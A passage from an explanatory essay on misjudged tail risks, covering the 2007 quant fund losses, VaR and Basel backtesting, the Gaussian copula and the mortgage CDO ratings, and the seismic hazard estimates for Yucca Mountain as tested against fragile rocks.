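Neither a heavier tail nor a changing standard deviation explains why these funds lost so much while most other investors did not. Khandani and Lo propose that the losses began with a single large seller. Losses on mortgages had hurt many investors in July, and a fund or bank trading desk that needed cash or wanted to cut its risk may have closed a big market-neutral portfolio because stocks are easy to sell. To close one, traders sell the stocks they own and buy back those they have sold short. This pushes the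 first group down and the second up, so every fund with the same positions loses on both. Lenders' demands and internal risk limits then push those funds to cut their positions too, which moves prices further.

Friday's rebound is good evidence for this account. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, prices would probably not have recovered so quickly. The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007) quotes a report in which Goldman also attributed the losses to deleveraging and limited liquidity rather than fundamental news about the firms.

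In a second study under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades. They found signs that funds had been closing such portfolios since July, and traced the main wave of selling to the morning of Monday 6 August. From Wednesday, market makers, who normally profit by taking the other side of others' trades, also withdrew money. Khandani and Lo call all of this speculative because they never saw a fund's positions. The general mechanism seems well supported, but nobody has publicly established who sold first.

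Their earlier paper uses a thought experiment to separate this mechanism from ordinary market risk. Several large funds buy every stock with an odd identification number and sell short every stock with an even one. The rule has no economic meaning, and past prices would give no cause for alarm. Yet if one fund has to close its portfolio quickly, all of them lose. The danger depends on how many other funds hold the same positions, and the price history that risk models use to estimate the tail does not include that number.

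The simulated strategy made money on 18 of 21 trading days in August 1998, while Long-Term Capital Management was failing, which could have falsely reassured investors. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because fewer funds then combined bonds with market-neutral stock portfolios, less money followed such strategies, and leverage was lower. The process generating returns had changed by 2007, so a longer record would not necessarily have improved estimates of the risk.

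The funds' own trading may also have lowered the standard deviation they used to measure their risk. Buying assets that have fallen and selling assets that have risen tends to dampen price swings. Managers can then use the lower standard deviation to justify more leverage, which makes the eventual forced selling larger.

Traders who all use similar models can move the market, whereas hydrologists who all use the same flood model don't affect the river. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand call this danger endogenous risk, meaning volatility that comes from feedback inside the financial system. Years before the August 2007 losses, Danielsson (2000) had already argued in *The Emperor has no Clothes* that market data depend on how market participants behave, so statistics from stable times give little guidance in a crisis. After the losses, an analyst named Rothman, whom Khandani and Lo quote, wrote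 that quantitative managers had become an asset class of their own, "creating our own contagion".

### Heavy tails in cotton prices

The other part of the error, the assumption of a thin tail, was much older. In 1900, the mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled price changes as independent and normally distributed. Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, showed that this model fitted cotton prices badly. He plotted how often price changes exceeded each size, with both axes logarithmic, using daily changes from around 1900 and around 1950 and monthly changes from 1880 to 1940. A normal distribution would curve steeply downwards on such a graph, but the cotton data fell in nearly straight lines, which indicates a power law. A curve with an exponent of 1.7 matched all three datasets apart from a change of scale. With that exponent, doubling the size of a price change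 makes it only about three times rarer.

An exponent below 2 means that the theoretical variance is infinite, so the standard deviation of a sample never settles, however much data the analyst collects. A "25-standard-deviation move" in such a market therefore has no fixed meaning. Most later work on stocks has found thinner tails than this, with a finite variance, though they are still much heavier than those of a normal distribution.

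Mandelbrot credited the economist Wesley Mitchell with noticing the excess of large price changes in 1915, and others with proving it in the 1920s. He also described how analysts avoided the problem by tracing each large change to a particular cause, removing the change from the data, and fitting a normal distribution to the rest. Usually there was no gap between the supposed outliers and the other data, so the choice of what to remove was arbitrary. Haver would have dismissed the Draupner crest as a measurement error for a similar reason.

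The economist Eugene Fama promptly extended Mandelbrot's model, as Mandelbrot (2001) recalls, but the normal distribution was far more convenient. With it, a bank could combine the standard deviations and correlations of thousands of holdings into one figure for the whole firm, and convert a daily figure to a monthly one by multiplying by the square root of the number of days. Correlations are undefined if the variance is infinite. The normal distribution also worked tolerably well for price changes of the sizes people checked, much as the Gumbel distribution did for city drains.

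### Value at Risk and its backtest

The best-known of these firm-wide figures is Value at Risk (VaR), which staff at JPMorgan developed around the start of the 1990s. A one-day 99% VaR of $50 million means a bank should lose more than $50 million on only 1% of days. If returns are normal with a mean near zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations.

*Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009) describes why VaR spread. JPMorgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted to know whether the risks of different trading desks cancelled out or added up, and VaR let him compare them in a daily report. JPMorgan then gave the method away. American regulators required firms to disclose their market risks, and VaR became the main tool for doing so. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let banks use their own VaR models to determine how much capital they needed.

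The committee's 1996 rules included a backtest, which compares a model's past estimates with actual results. Supervisors count the days, out of the last 250, on which a bank lost more than its 99% VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three such exceptions. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where its capital requirement generally rises, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume the model is faulty.

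This test can catch a model that is wrong about ordinary bad days, but it reveals little about the tail. Suppose returns follow the Student distribution in the table above but a bank assumes they are normal. Losses then exceed its VaR on 1.5% of days instead of 1%, or about 3.8 times in 250. If days are independent, the bank has about a two-in-three chance of staying in the green zone in a given year, and less than a 1% chance of reaching the red zone. At the 95% level, which some firms prefer, losses exceed the normal VaR on only 4% of days instead of 5%, so the model looks slightly too cautious. The test also counts exceptions without regard to their size, so a bank with three 25-sigma losses in a year and no other exceptions would be in the green zone.

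VaR leaves out the worst 1% of outcomes, and traders could exploit this. Till Guldimann, who led the team that developed VaR, told Nocera that managers whose pay depended on making profits with low VaR had loaded up on positions that earned small, steady gains and very rarely lost a great deal. Selling insurance against a company's default is an example. The potential large losses fell within the omitted 1%. Danielsson (2001) had warned that VaR could give regulators misleading information about risk.

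After the crisis, the Basel Committee made banks add a stressed VaR, calculated from a period of severe losses. This addressed a complaint from Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, that risk models had mostly used data from two euphoric decades. In 2016 the committee replaced VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, but kept VaR for backtesting. As of 2026, the European Union and the United Kingdom had postponed their versions of the 2016 rules until 2027 or later.

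Expected shortfall accounts for the size of the worst losses, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the tail. A bank that assumes normal returns will calculate an expected shortfall of 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as its old VaR. With the Student distribution it would be about 2.8. Stressed data don't solve the problem of crowding either, since a market-neutral fund that chose August 1998 as its stress period would have found mostly profits.

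### Models for ordinary days

Several risk managers told Nocera that critics blamed VaR for failing at something it was never meant to do. Aaron Brown, formerly of Morgan Stanley, called it a "peacetime statistic" and argued that a firm that ignores the 99% of days that VaR covers will not have a business. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, replied that a firm's survival depends on the remaining 1%, and that a precise-looking number encourages people to take more risk. VaR is useful for comparing trading desks or noticing that risk has risen since last week, but it becomes dangerous when a bank uses it to decide how much capital it needs to survive a disaster, a use the Basel rules encouraged.

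The best example for the defence is Goldman's own response in December 2006, when its mortgage business lost money on ten consecutive days. The losses were small, but Viniar and his colleagues compared profits and losses with the risk models every day, and the run worried them. About 15 people met for three hours to review the firm's positions, and Goldman then sold or hedged many of its mortgage holdings. It avoided much of what other banks lost in 2007 on mortgage securities, whose ratings depended on assumptions about how likely loans were to default together.

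Ten losing days in a row are suggestive but not overwhelming evidence. If a desk has a 50% chance of losing money each day, independently of other days, it has about an 11% chance of such a run in a year. With a 40% daily chance of loss, that falls to about 1.5%. The meeting was worthwhile because a false alarm would have wasted only a few hours, and because the traders could add what they knew about the market.

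The warning also came from small, frequent losses, so noticing it required no estimate of the tail. But Goldman's asset managers wrote afterwards that it was not clear there had been any obvious early warning signs for their stock fund, and that nobody could have forecast the extent of the selling. Khandani and Lo partly disagree in their second study, where they show that portfolios built on standard measures of whether a stock is cheap had declined steadily through July. But they found this pattern after the event, and acknowledge that the decline would have been unremarkable without what followed.

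## Mortgage securities rated as nearly safe, 2004 to 2008

In June 2006 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) assumed that a mortgage security rated BBB had about a 0.5% chance of defaulting within three years. By July 2009, 56% of the BBB securities that banks had issued from 2005 to 2007 against subprime mortgages (American home loans to people with weak credit) had defaulted, according to *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011). Major banks and insurers lost about two and a half times as much on securities built out of these, most of which were rated AAA, the top rating.

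The stock funds that lost money in August 2007 had no estimate of how many others held the same shares. The rating agencies did estimate how correlated defaults on mortgage securities would be, but their estimate was far too low.

### Pools and layers

A bank turns mortgages into securities by pooling a large number of them and selling investors claims on the borrowers' payments. It ranks the claims in layers, called tranches, so that some are safer than the average mortgage and others are riskier. The bottom layer takes the first losses, the next loses money only after the bottom layer is worthless, and the top layer loses money last.

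*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example with two bonds, each of which pays $1 but has a 10% chance of paying nothing. The bonds are pooled, and a junior and a senior claim, each for $1, are issued against the pool. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond. With three independent bonds and three claims, the top claim fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two thirds of the money is in claims safer than any of the bonds.

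Bankers can then repeat the process with the junior claims. The junior claim on two independent bonds fails 19% of the time. If a bank pools two junior claims from separate pairs of bonds and layers them again, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time, provided all four bonds default independently. A layered pool of bonds or loans is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. The most damaging were mortgage CDOs, whose pools contained layers of mortgage securities instead of ordinary bonds. About 60% of the world's layered securities had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

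### One bad year in ten

Take a pool of 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of defaulting this year, and a layer that loses money if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is

$$P(N>15)=\sum_{k=16}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{100-k}\approx\frac{1}{27{,}000}$$

Suppose instead that one year in ten is bad, with a default rate of 23%, and that the rate in other years is 3%. The average is still 5%, so each loan looks as risky as before. But in a bad year, the chance that more than 15 loans default is about 97%. The layer therefore loses money about one year in ten, some 2,600 times as often as it would if defaults were independent.

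Data on individual loans give little warning of this. The correlation between the defaults of any two loans is only about 0.08, and the chance that both default is just 0.61%, compared with 0.25% if defaults were independent. An eight-year record also has a 43% chance of containing no bad year. An analyst with such a record would see a 3% default rate and no sign of dependence, and would estimate the chance of a loss at about 1 in 19 million.

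The problem gets much worse in the second round, when a bank combines this same layer from many such pools. If all the pools are exposed to the same bad years, the correlation between any two of the layers is about 0.96. The first round of pooling has averaged out the borrowers' individual misfortunes, so almost all the remaining risk is that of a bad year, which further pooling can't reduce.

### The Gaussian copula

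Analysts needed a way to combine separate default probabilities into the probability of many defaults together, and a copula is a function that does this. *On Default Correlation* (Li 1999, revised 2000) proposed using copulas to join the probability distributions of when different borrowers default. David Li had taught with an actuary who was using copulas to price annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse makes the other's more likely (MacKenzie and Spears 2014, *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*).

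The Gaussian copula joins the separate probabilities as if normally distributed scores lay behind them. In the simplest version, each borrower i has a score

$$X_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,M+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

and defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which the analyst sets to match the borrower's own default probability p. M stands for the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Z_i for borrower i's own luck. All of these are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. For a given state of the economy, the chance of default is

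$$p(M)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,M}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.3, about 2.5% of loans default in an average economy, 26% when M is two standard deviations below average, and half when it is three below. Because M has a thin tail, the last of these happens only about once in 740 periods.

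The formula also implies that when one very safe security defaults, another is unlikely to. If two securities have a correlation of 0.3 and each has a 5% probability of default, the second has a 14% chance of defaulting when the first does. If each has a 0.1% probability of default, that chance is only 1.5%, and it approaches zero as defaults become rarer. With the same correlation but a copula based on Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, this chance never falls below about 16%.

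But a Gaussian copula can still produce many joint defaults. If we set ρ to about 0.25, to match the correlation between pairs of loans in the bad-year example, the layer has about a 1 in 15 chance of losing money. The true chance is 1 in 10, so this error is small compared with the one from assuming independence.

### The agencies' choice of 0.3

The rating agencies had one group of analysts for mortgage securities and another for CDOs. When mortgage CDOs appeared, the CDO analysts took the other group's ratings as given and treated each mortgage security much like a company's bond. S&P set the correlation between mortgage securities of the same type at 0.3, the figure it used for companies in the same industry, and Moody's used a similar figure. So few mortgage securities had defaulted that nobody could estimate the correlation reliably. The choice looked cautious compared with an analysis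 of 1995 to 2002, cited by MacKenzie, that found an average correlation of only 0.06 between the losses on pairs of mortgage pools.

That analysis measured the pools' total losses in a period without a national fall in house prices, but the agencies needed to know how the lower layers of those pools would perform in a bad year. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried to find out by simulating defaults on the underlying mortgages and counting how often the BBB layers failed together. They got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they thought their method was simplistic and mortgage CDOs were not their responsibility at the time.

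Suppose two BBB securities each have a default probability of 0.5%. Under the Gaussian copula, if one defaults, the other's chance of defaulting is about 4% at a correlation of 0.3 and about 34% at 0.8. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB layers uneconomic.

The agencies did better with CDOs built from corporate CDOs. A single group rated both stages, so its analysts merged the underlying pools and modelled the companies' debts directly. The agencies earned fees for these ratings too, which suggests that splitting the work between departments caused part of the error.

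Mortgage CDOs also held many of the same securities. An earlier version of the Philadelphia Fed study *Collateral damage* found that banks had placed or referenced about 5,500 BBB subprime bonds about 37,000 times in these CDOs, an average of nearly seven times each.

### How small errors grew

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money when one did. Defaults had a correlation of 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the middle layer absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool's value, and the senior layer absorbed anything above that. They then combined the 40 middle layers into a second-round CDO and divided it into layers the same way. The table below gives the resulting ratings, without plus or minus signs.

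| Assumption | Senior layer, first round | Middle layer, second round | Senior layer, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | A | below the scale | AAA |
| Default probability 12.5% | BBB | below the scale | B |
| Correlation 0.4 | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation 0.6 | BBB | C | AAA |
| Correlation 0.8 | BB | CC | AA |

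Raising the default probability from 5% to 10% reduces the expected payoff of the first-round senior layer by only 0.01%, but it halves the expected payoff of the second-round middle layer. An analyst could easily misjudge the default probability of a new type of borrower by that much.

The second-round senior layer looks safe mainly because the correlation between pools is zero in every row of the table. Real mortgage pools all depended on American house prices, so the table probably understates the risk to the top layers of mortgage CDOs.

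### Expected and actual defaults

MacKenzie compares the three-year default probabilities in S&P's CDO model with what happened to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Assumed in June 2006 | Defaulted by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

The AAA layers of the mortgage securities themselves mostly survived, although agencies downgraded many of them. The AAA layers of mortgage CDOs did much worse. Fideres, a consultancy critical of the agencies, reports that half of the AAA mortgage CDO securities that S&P rated in 2006 later defaulted, although the rating implied a default probability below 0.01%. The exact figure deserves some caution, but other estimates also imply heavy losses on AAA layers. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) estimated write-downs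 of $420 billion on 727 mortgage CDOs originally worth $641 billion. The lower layers were far too small to absorb a 65% loss. *ABS CDO Losses and Valuation* forecast that 86% of the senior AAA layers of 2006 and 2007 CDOs built mainly from lower-rated subprime securities would default.

### The formula and the data

Felix Salmon's 2009 Wired article *The formula that killed Wall Street* made Li's copula the best-known explanation. MacKenzie and Spears think this is largely wrong. The agencies mostly used simpler models derived from the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek's work in the late 1980s. These models represented only whether a borrower defaulted within a fixed period. S&P did not adopt a model like Li's until December 2005.

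The table of defaults gives another reason to doubt this explanation. A copula joins separate default probabilities but takes each one as given, so no copula could have corrected S&P's figure for BBB securities, which was too low by a factor of more than 100. Even for the joint defaults, the correlation of 0.3 probably did more harm than the formula's thin tail.

Both inputs came from favorable years. Records of subprime mortgage securities began in the 1990s and covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession. According to the FCIC, the official US inquiry into the crisis, analysts expected good loans elsewhere to offset losses in one region, because the country had seen no large national fall in house prices since the Great Depression. Coval and colleagues describe a March 2007 call in which an investment firm asked the rating agency Fitch about its model.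 Fitch said the model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or mid single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. The model would start to break down if prices stayed flat, and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period. A 2% annual fall might damage layers rated as high as AA or AAA.

Subprime lending also grew, from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while borrowers' average credit quality fell. The traditional buyers of BBB layers had a week to examine the mortgages. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of these layers, often after less than a day's analysis. MacKenzie suggests that this removed a check on careless lending, though other causes, such as falling house prices and unemployment, also drove defaults. If so, the agencies' ratings helped make their own default data out of date.

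### Fees and convenient models

Issuers paid for the ratings and could choose the agencies that offered better ones. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating layered securities, more than from rating corporate bonds. In an April 2007 e-mail quoted by Coval and colleagues, an analyst at a rating agency worried that its model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk. Banks also had a reason not to question the ratings, since regulators let them hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones.

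A bank building a CDO could download S&P's model and keep changing the contents until the top layers passed. This was an important difference from corporate bonds, and a committee of central banks overlooked it in 2005 when it concluded that the conflict of interest created by issuers paying for ratings was no worse for layered securities. Two interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA layers. High yields usually mean that other investors see more risk, so these programs systematically picked securities whose risk the model missed.

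Falling standards at the rating agencies explain less of the underestimate. MacKenzie cites a study that found that, for mortgage pools of the same quality, the share of securities below AAA fell by about 20% between mid-2005 and mid-2007. In a typical deal, that means a fall from about 24% to 19%, whereas default rates were 12 to more than 300 times those assumed.

It also seems unlikely that everyone knew the top layers were unsafe. The FCIC found that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS believed their own models and kept the supposedly safest layers, although MacKenzie notes that these layers were hard to sell because they paid so little interest. Morgan Stanley is a clearer case. One group of its traders bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities, but the same group also took on the risk of the top layers of mortgage CDOs and lost $9 billion.

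### What the modellers knew

Many of the people who built and used Gaussian copula models disliked them. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, draw on interviews with 29 financial modellers, eight of whom they interviewed before the crisis. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the model, and all five acknowledged faults. The four more senior ones, including two who had made important contributions to the model, were plainly negative. A common complaint was that modellers had to use a different correlation for each layer of the same pool to match market prices, even though the correlation in the model is a property of the pool and should be the same for every layer.

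These criticisms predate the 2008 crisis, but they may partly be hindsight about May 2005, when the models temporarily failed to match market prices at all.

The modellers kept using the copula largely because their banks' accounts depended on it. A CDO deal might last ten years, but traders wanted the whole expected profit to count towards that year's bonus. Auditors would accept that only if the bank could value the deal credibly and show that it had hedged the risks. Both the auditors and the bank's risk managers used the standard model to judge this. A trader with a better model would have held hedges that looked wrong to colleagues, and could have lost money for years while other banks kept pricing with the old one. J.P. Morgan's modellers developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only about a year later, because everyone else had.

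Most of these modellers worked on CDOs made from corporate debt, where losses were large but did not threaten the banks' survival. Other departments often handled mortgage CDOs, and they relied more heavily on the rating agencies. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, the person gave him a blank stare, because the firm had no model of its own.

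After the crisis, banks adjusted the Gaussian copula to account for lenders recovering less from each default when the economy is bad. The copula was still the standard model for CDOs in 2013.

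## Yucca Mountain, where the assumed tail was too heavy

In 1998, experts working for the US Department of Energy completed a study of earthquake hazards at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the planned store for the country's most radioactive waste. When analysts extended the results to shaking with an annual chance of 1 in 100 million, they got a peak acceleration of 11 times gravity (11 g) and a peak ground velocity of 13 m/s. The strongest earthquake records up to about 2010 reached roughly 4 g and 3.2 m/s. The evidence against this estimate came from researchers who examined rocks that had not fallen and cavities that had not cracked, rather than from a disaster.

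The five earlier cases all attracted attention because something extreme happened, and cases selected that way will almost all be underestimates. Suppose engineers estimate that a dangerous flood has a return period of 10,000 years at each of 1,000 sites, but the true figure is 1,000 years at half of the sites and 100,000 years at the other half. Over 50 years, about 24 sites in the first half will flood, and probably none in the second. Anyone who studied only the floods would conclude that engineers always underestimate the danger, although they overestimated it just as often.

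### Shaking with a chance of 1 in 100 million

The Department of Energy planned to put nuclear waste in tunnels about 300 m below the crest of the mountain. Regulations required it to consider ground motions with an annual chance as low as 1 in 100 million (King, Coppersmith and Quittmeyer, 2004, *Bounding Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*). That is a 1 in 10,000 chance over the 10,000 years the store had to be safe.

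This seems an impossible thing to estimate for a mountain that is itself only about 10 million years old. But large earthquakes are rare there, and their rarity accounts for much of the small probability. Analysts calculate the annual rate of shaking stronger than z by adding up the possible earthquakes:

$$\nu(z)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,P(Z>z \mid \text{earthquake } i)$$

Here λ_i is the annual rate of earthquake i, and the other factor is the chance that it shakes the site harder than z. If a large earthquake strikes nearby once in 100,000 years, the analyst needs to find the level of shaking that only one in 1,000 such earthquakes would exceed.

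The 1998 study modelled that second factor with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the shaking is normally distributed. Each additional standard deviation multiplies the shaking by a constant, typically 1.5 to 2. The distribution has no upper limit, and its tail is heavy, although it falls faster than any power law.

*Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013), a US Geological Survey report, presents the results. The Department of Energy had set up the committee behind the report in 2003 to investigate them.

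| Annual chance | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

These figures are for a reference outcrop of hard rock. At the depth of the tunnels the velocities are about a sixth lower.

### Why the estimates were so high

The lognormal distribution alone does not produce such figures. Hanks and colleagues built a simpler model from newer records, with one large earthquake on the two main nearby faults every 30,000 years. At tunnel depth, the median velocity in such an earthquake is 0.125 m/s, and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.70. Shaking with an annual chance of 1 in 100 million is then the level that 3 in 10,000 of these earthquakes would exceed. That level is 3.4 standard deviations above the median, or about 1.4 m/s, compared with nearly 11 m/s in the 1998 study.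 The simple model leaves out smaller earthquakes and all disagreement between experts, so its result is probably somewhat low. Still, both calculations use a lognormal distribution with no upper limit, and doubling the simple model's median and raising its standard deviation to 1.1 would bring its result up to the 1998 figure.

The standard deviation was too large partly because of how analysts used the data. No site has recorded many strong earthquakes, so they pooled records from many places and treated differences between places as if they were variation over time at one place. But some sites shake harder than others in every earthquake because of the ground beneath them, and ignoring this gives every site a small chance of shaking as hard as the worst one. In *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, Stamatakos (2017) calls the resulting variability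 the main contributor to the extreme values. Mixing populations therefore exaggerated the danger at Yucca Mountain, unlike on the Ahr, where it hid the danger.

Averaging the experts' models raised the estimates further. Seven ground-motion experts each supplied a median and a standard deviation, along with their uncertainty about both, and the study weighted them equally. As in the Vargas reanalysis, the models with the heaviest tails dominated the average. With the doubled median, a velocity of 11 m/s is thousands of times as likely with a standard deviation of 1.1 as with a standard deviation of 0.7.

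Hanks and colleagues reject cutting the distribution off at two or three standard deviations, as analysts often do, because recorded velocities follow the lognormal distribution up to at least three standard deviations and no theory supports a limit there. Stamatakos, however, describes a 2010 analysis, which he co-authored, of accelerations in aftershocks of the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. Very large accelerations were rarer than the lognormal distribution predicted, and a generalized Pareto distribution (the counterpart of the GEV for values above a high threshold) fitted the tail better. One aftershock sequence can't settle which family of distributions is right for Yucca Mountain, but the analysis shows that researchers can check this part of the tail against data.

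### How survival limits a hazard

If an object has a chance p of breaking each year, and the years are independent, its chance of surviving for T years is

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$$

The chance of surviving T years falls to 5% when the annual chance of breaking, p, is about 3/T. An object that has stood in a fragile state for 70,000 years is therefore hard to reconcile with an annual chance of breaking above about 1 in 23,000. This estimate doesn't require any earthquake measurements from that period.

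To test a hazard curve, researchers must also know how much shaking would break the object. Baker, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Fragile Geologic Structures as Indicators of Unexceeded Ground Motions*, combine the two:

$$p=\int P(\text{breaks}\mid z)\,\left|\frac{d\nu}{dz}\right|\,dz$$

For each strength of shaking, they multiply the chance that such shaking would break the object by how often the hazard curve predicts it. If the object would almost certainly have broken under that curve, they scale the whole curve down until the object's chance of survival reaches 5%.

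Yucca Mountain has two kinds of suitable object. The first is the rock around the planned tunnels, which is full of cavities that gas left as volcanic ash cooled 12.8 million years ago. Engineers crushed large samples in a laboratory and used simulations to work out what damage strong shaking would leave. They found no such damage in the tunnels already dug there. The second is the precariously balanced rocks and stacks of rocks on the mountain's western cliffs, about 100 of which researchers have documented. They modelled the shapes of nine of these and simulated their response to earthquakes to estimate how easily they would topple.

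The last column of this table, from Hanks and colleagues, gives the factor by which the 1998 mean curve would have to fall for each object to have a 5% chance of survival.

| Object | Years in a fragile state | Velocity it mainly tests (m/s) | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Cubed (balanced rock) | 50,000–70,000 | 0.13 | 21–30 times |
| Tripod (stack) | 60,000–75,000 | 0.22 | 22–27 times |
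| Nichole (balanced rock) | at least 180,000–200,000 | 0.31 | 35–39 times |
| Len (stack) | 63,000–77,000 | 0.16 | 5.4–6.6 times |
| Cavities, if the rock is weaker | 12 million | 1.67 | 18 times |
| Cavities, if the rock is stronger | 12 million | 2.75 | 2.7 times |

If the rock is weaker, the 1998 curve gives the cavities a 4.5 in a million chance of damage each year, which makes their chance of surviving for 12.8 million years about 10⁻²⁵. If the rock is stronger, the table implies a survival chance of roughly 1 in 3,000. The curve fails the test either way, but the size of the error depends heavily on how strong the rock is.

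The balanced rocks test the 1998 curve at velocities far below the extreme values, where it predicted fairly frequent shaking. According to the table, shaking strong enough to topple Matt Cubed should have occurred about once every 800 years. The rocks show that the study overestimated moderately strong shaking too, but they are little evidence about shaking of 10 m/s. McGarr (2003), a consultant to the board, had already suggested in *Comments to Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board regarding the Joint Panel Meeting* that the motions calculated for the repository's first 100 to 300 years, though fairly realistic, might be about twice as high as they should be for the local geology.

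Studying only survivors can also bias the result, just as studying only disasters can. Researchers find the rocks that are still standing, and nobody knows how many have fallen. If 20 similar rocks once stood on a cliff and each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, we would expect to find one. This bias matters for a curve that only just fails the test. It can't make the 1998 curve pass, because under that curve even thousands of rocks like Matt Cubed would have left no survivors after 50,000 years. Earthquakes also shake all the rocks on a cliff at once, so the rocks tend to stand or fall together, which makes a lucky survivor less likely.

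Nuclear tests about 50 km away produced shaking of the predicted strength. Near the explosions, ground acceleration reached 5 to 10 g, ground velocity reached 5 to 10 m/s, and cliffs shattered. One test removed 2 to 4 m from a ridge, as much as erosion removes from Yucca Mountain's cliffs in 200,000 to 400,000 years. The slopes below those cliffs hold fewer boulders than ordinary erosion should have produced, so Hanks and colleagues conclude that no such shaking has occurred there for at least 250,000 years and perhaps 500,000. But under the 1998 curve, shaking of 5 m/s at the cliffs had only about a 15% to 30% chance of occurring in that time, so the intact cliffs are weak evidence against the curve.

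### What rock can transmit

The best evidence against the most extreme values is the limited strength of rock. Under enough force, rock cracks or crushes, which absorbs energy and caps the motion it can pass on. The usual theory of earthquake waves leaves out this cap. In that theory, rock is perfectly elastic, so doubling the force always doubles the motion.

The geophysicist D. J. Andrews and colleagues estimated this cap in 2007 by simulating an earthquake that released nearly all the stress on the Solitario Canyon Fault, which runs along the foot of the mountain. The fault slipped 15 m, more than twice as far as in any known earthquake of this type. Even so, the horizontal velocity at the tunnels reached only 4.3 m/s in perfectly elastic rock and 3.6 m/s when the rock could yield. On the 1998 mean curve, the annual chance of exceeding 3.6 m/s is about 3 in 10 million, and the curve continues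 to nearly 11 m/s.

The cap is uncertain because it depends on friction along the fault and on the stress already in the rock. Andrews and colleagues thought the most extreme assumptions could raise the velocities by a third, which would still leave them at little more than half the 1998 value. The simulations were also two-dimensional, and similar three-dimensional simulations produced velocities only about 0.6 times as high.

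This limit has a much better basis than the one in the Kelowna temperature model. Andrews and colleagues derived it from mechanics, whereas the Kelowna limit came from a shape parameter fitted to 37 annual maxima. It also shows that the average obscured useful disagreement in 1998. The median curve stays below the limit even at an annual chance of 1 in 100 million, so about half of the ground-motion models that the experts considered were compatible with it.

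### Revised curves and disputed ages

The Department of Energy lowered its hazard curves while the regulator was reviewing its licence application. Stamatakos describes two adjustments. The first was based on the strain at which the rock around the tunnels would show damage. The second, which lowered the extreme values more, was based on an expert panel's estimate of the largest plausible stress drop (the amount by which an earthquake reduces the stress on a fault).

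In a report finished in 2013, Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 curve significantly overstated the hazard, even for shaking with an annual chance as high as 1 in 1,000. They attributed the overstatement at that level mainly to older models that predicted too much shaking in a typical earthquake. Nobody had planned a full new hazard study when they finished the report, and they thought the waste repository was unlikely to go ahead.

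The ages of the balanced rocks are the weakest part of the argument. Researchers measured chlorine-36, which cosmic rays produce in exposed rock, to estimate how long each surface had been uncovered. But a surface can be exposed long before erosion makes the rock on it unstable, so these ages are probably closer to upper limits. Thin layers of desert varnish on the rocks give an age of only about 15,000 years, which Hanks and colleagues treat as a minimum. If that age were correct, the reduction needed would fall to about 6 times for Matt Cubed and 1.3 times for Len. Len would then hardly contradict the 1998 curve, though Matt Cubed still would.

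The rocks were also sturdier in the past. Baker and colleagues tried two models in which a rock gradually becomes easier to topple over 200,000 years. The two gave nearly the same result. In both, a rock's survival was a test of stronger shaking than in a model with constant fragility. Probably only two of the rocks that Hanks and colleagues dated had become fragile before the largest known local earthquake, about 77,000 years ago. Rocks that became fragile later can't show how strongly that earthquake shook the mountain.

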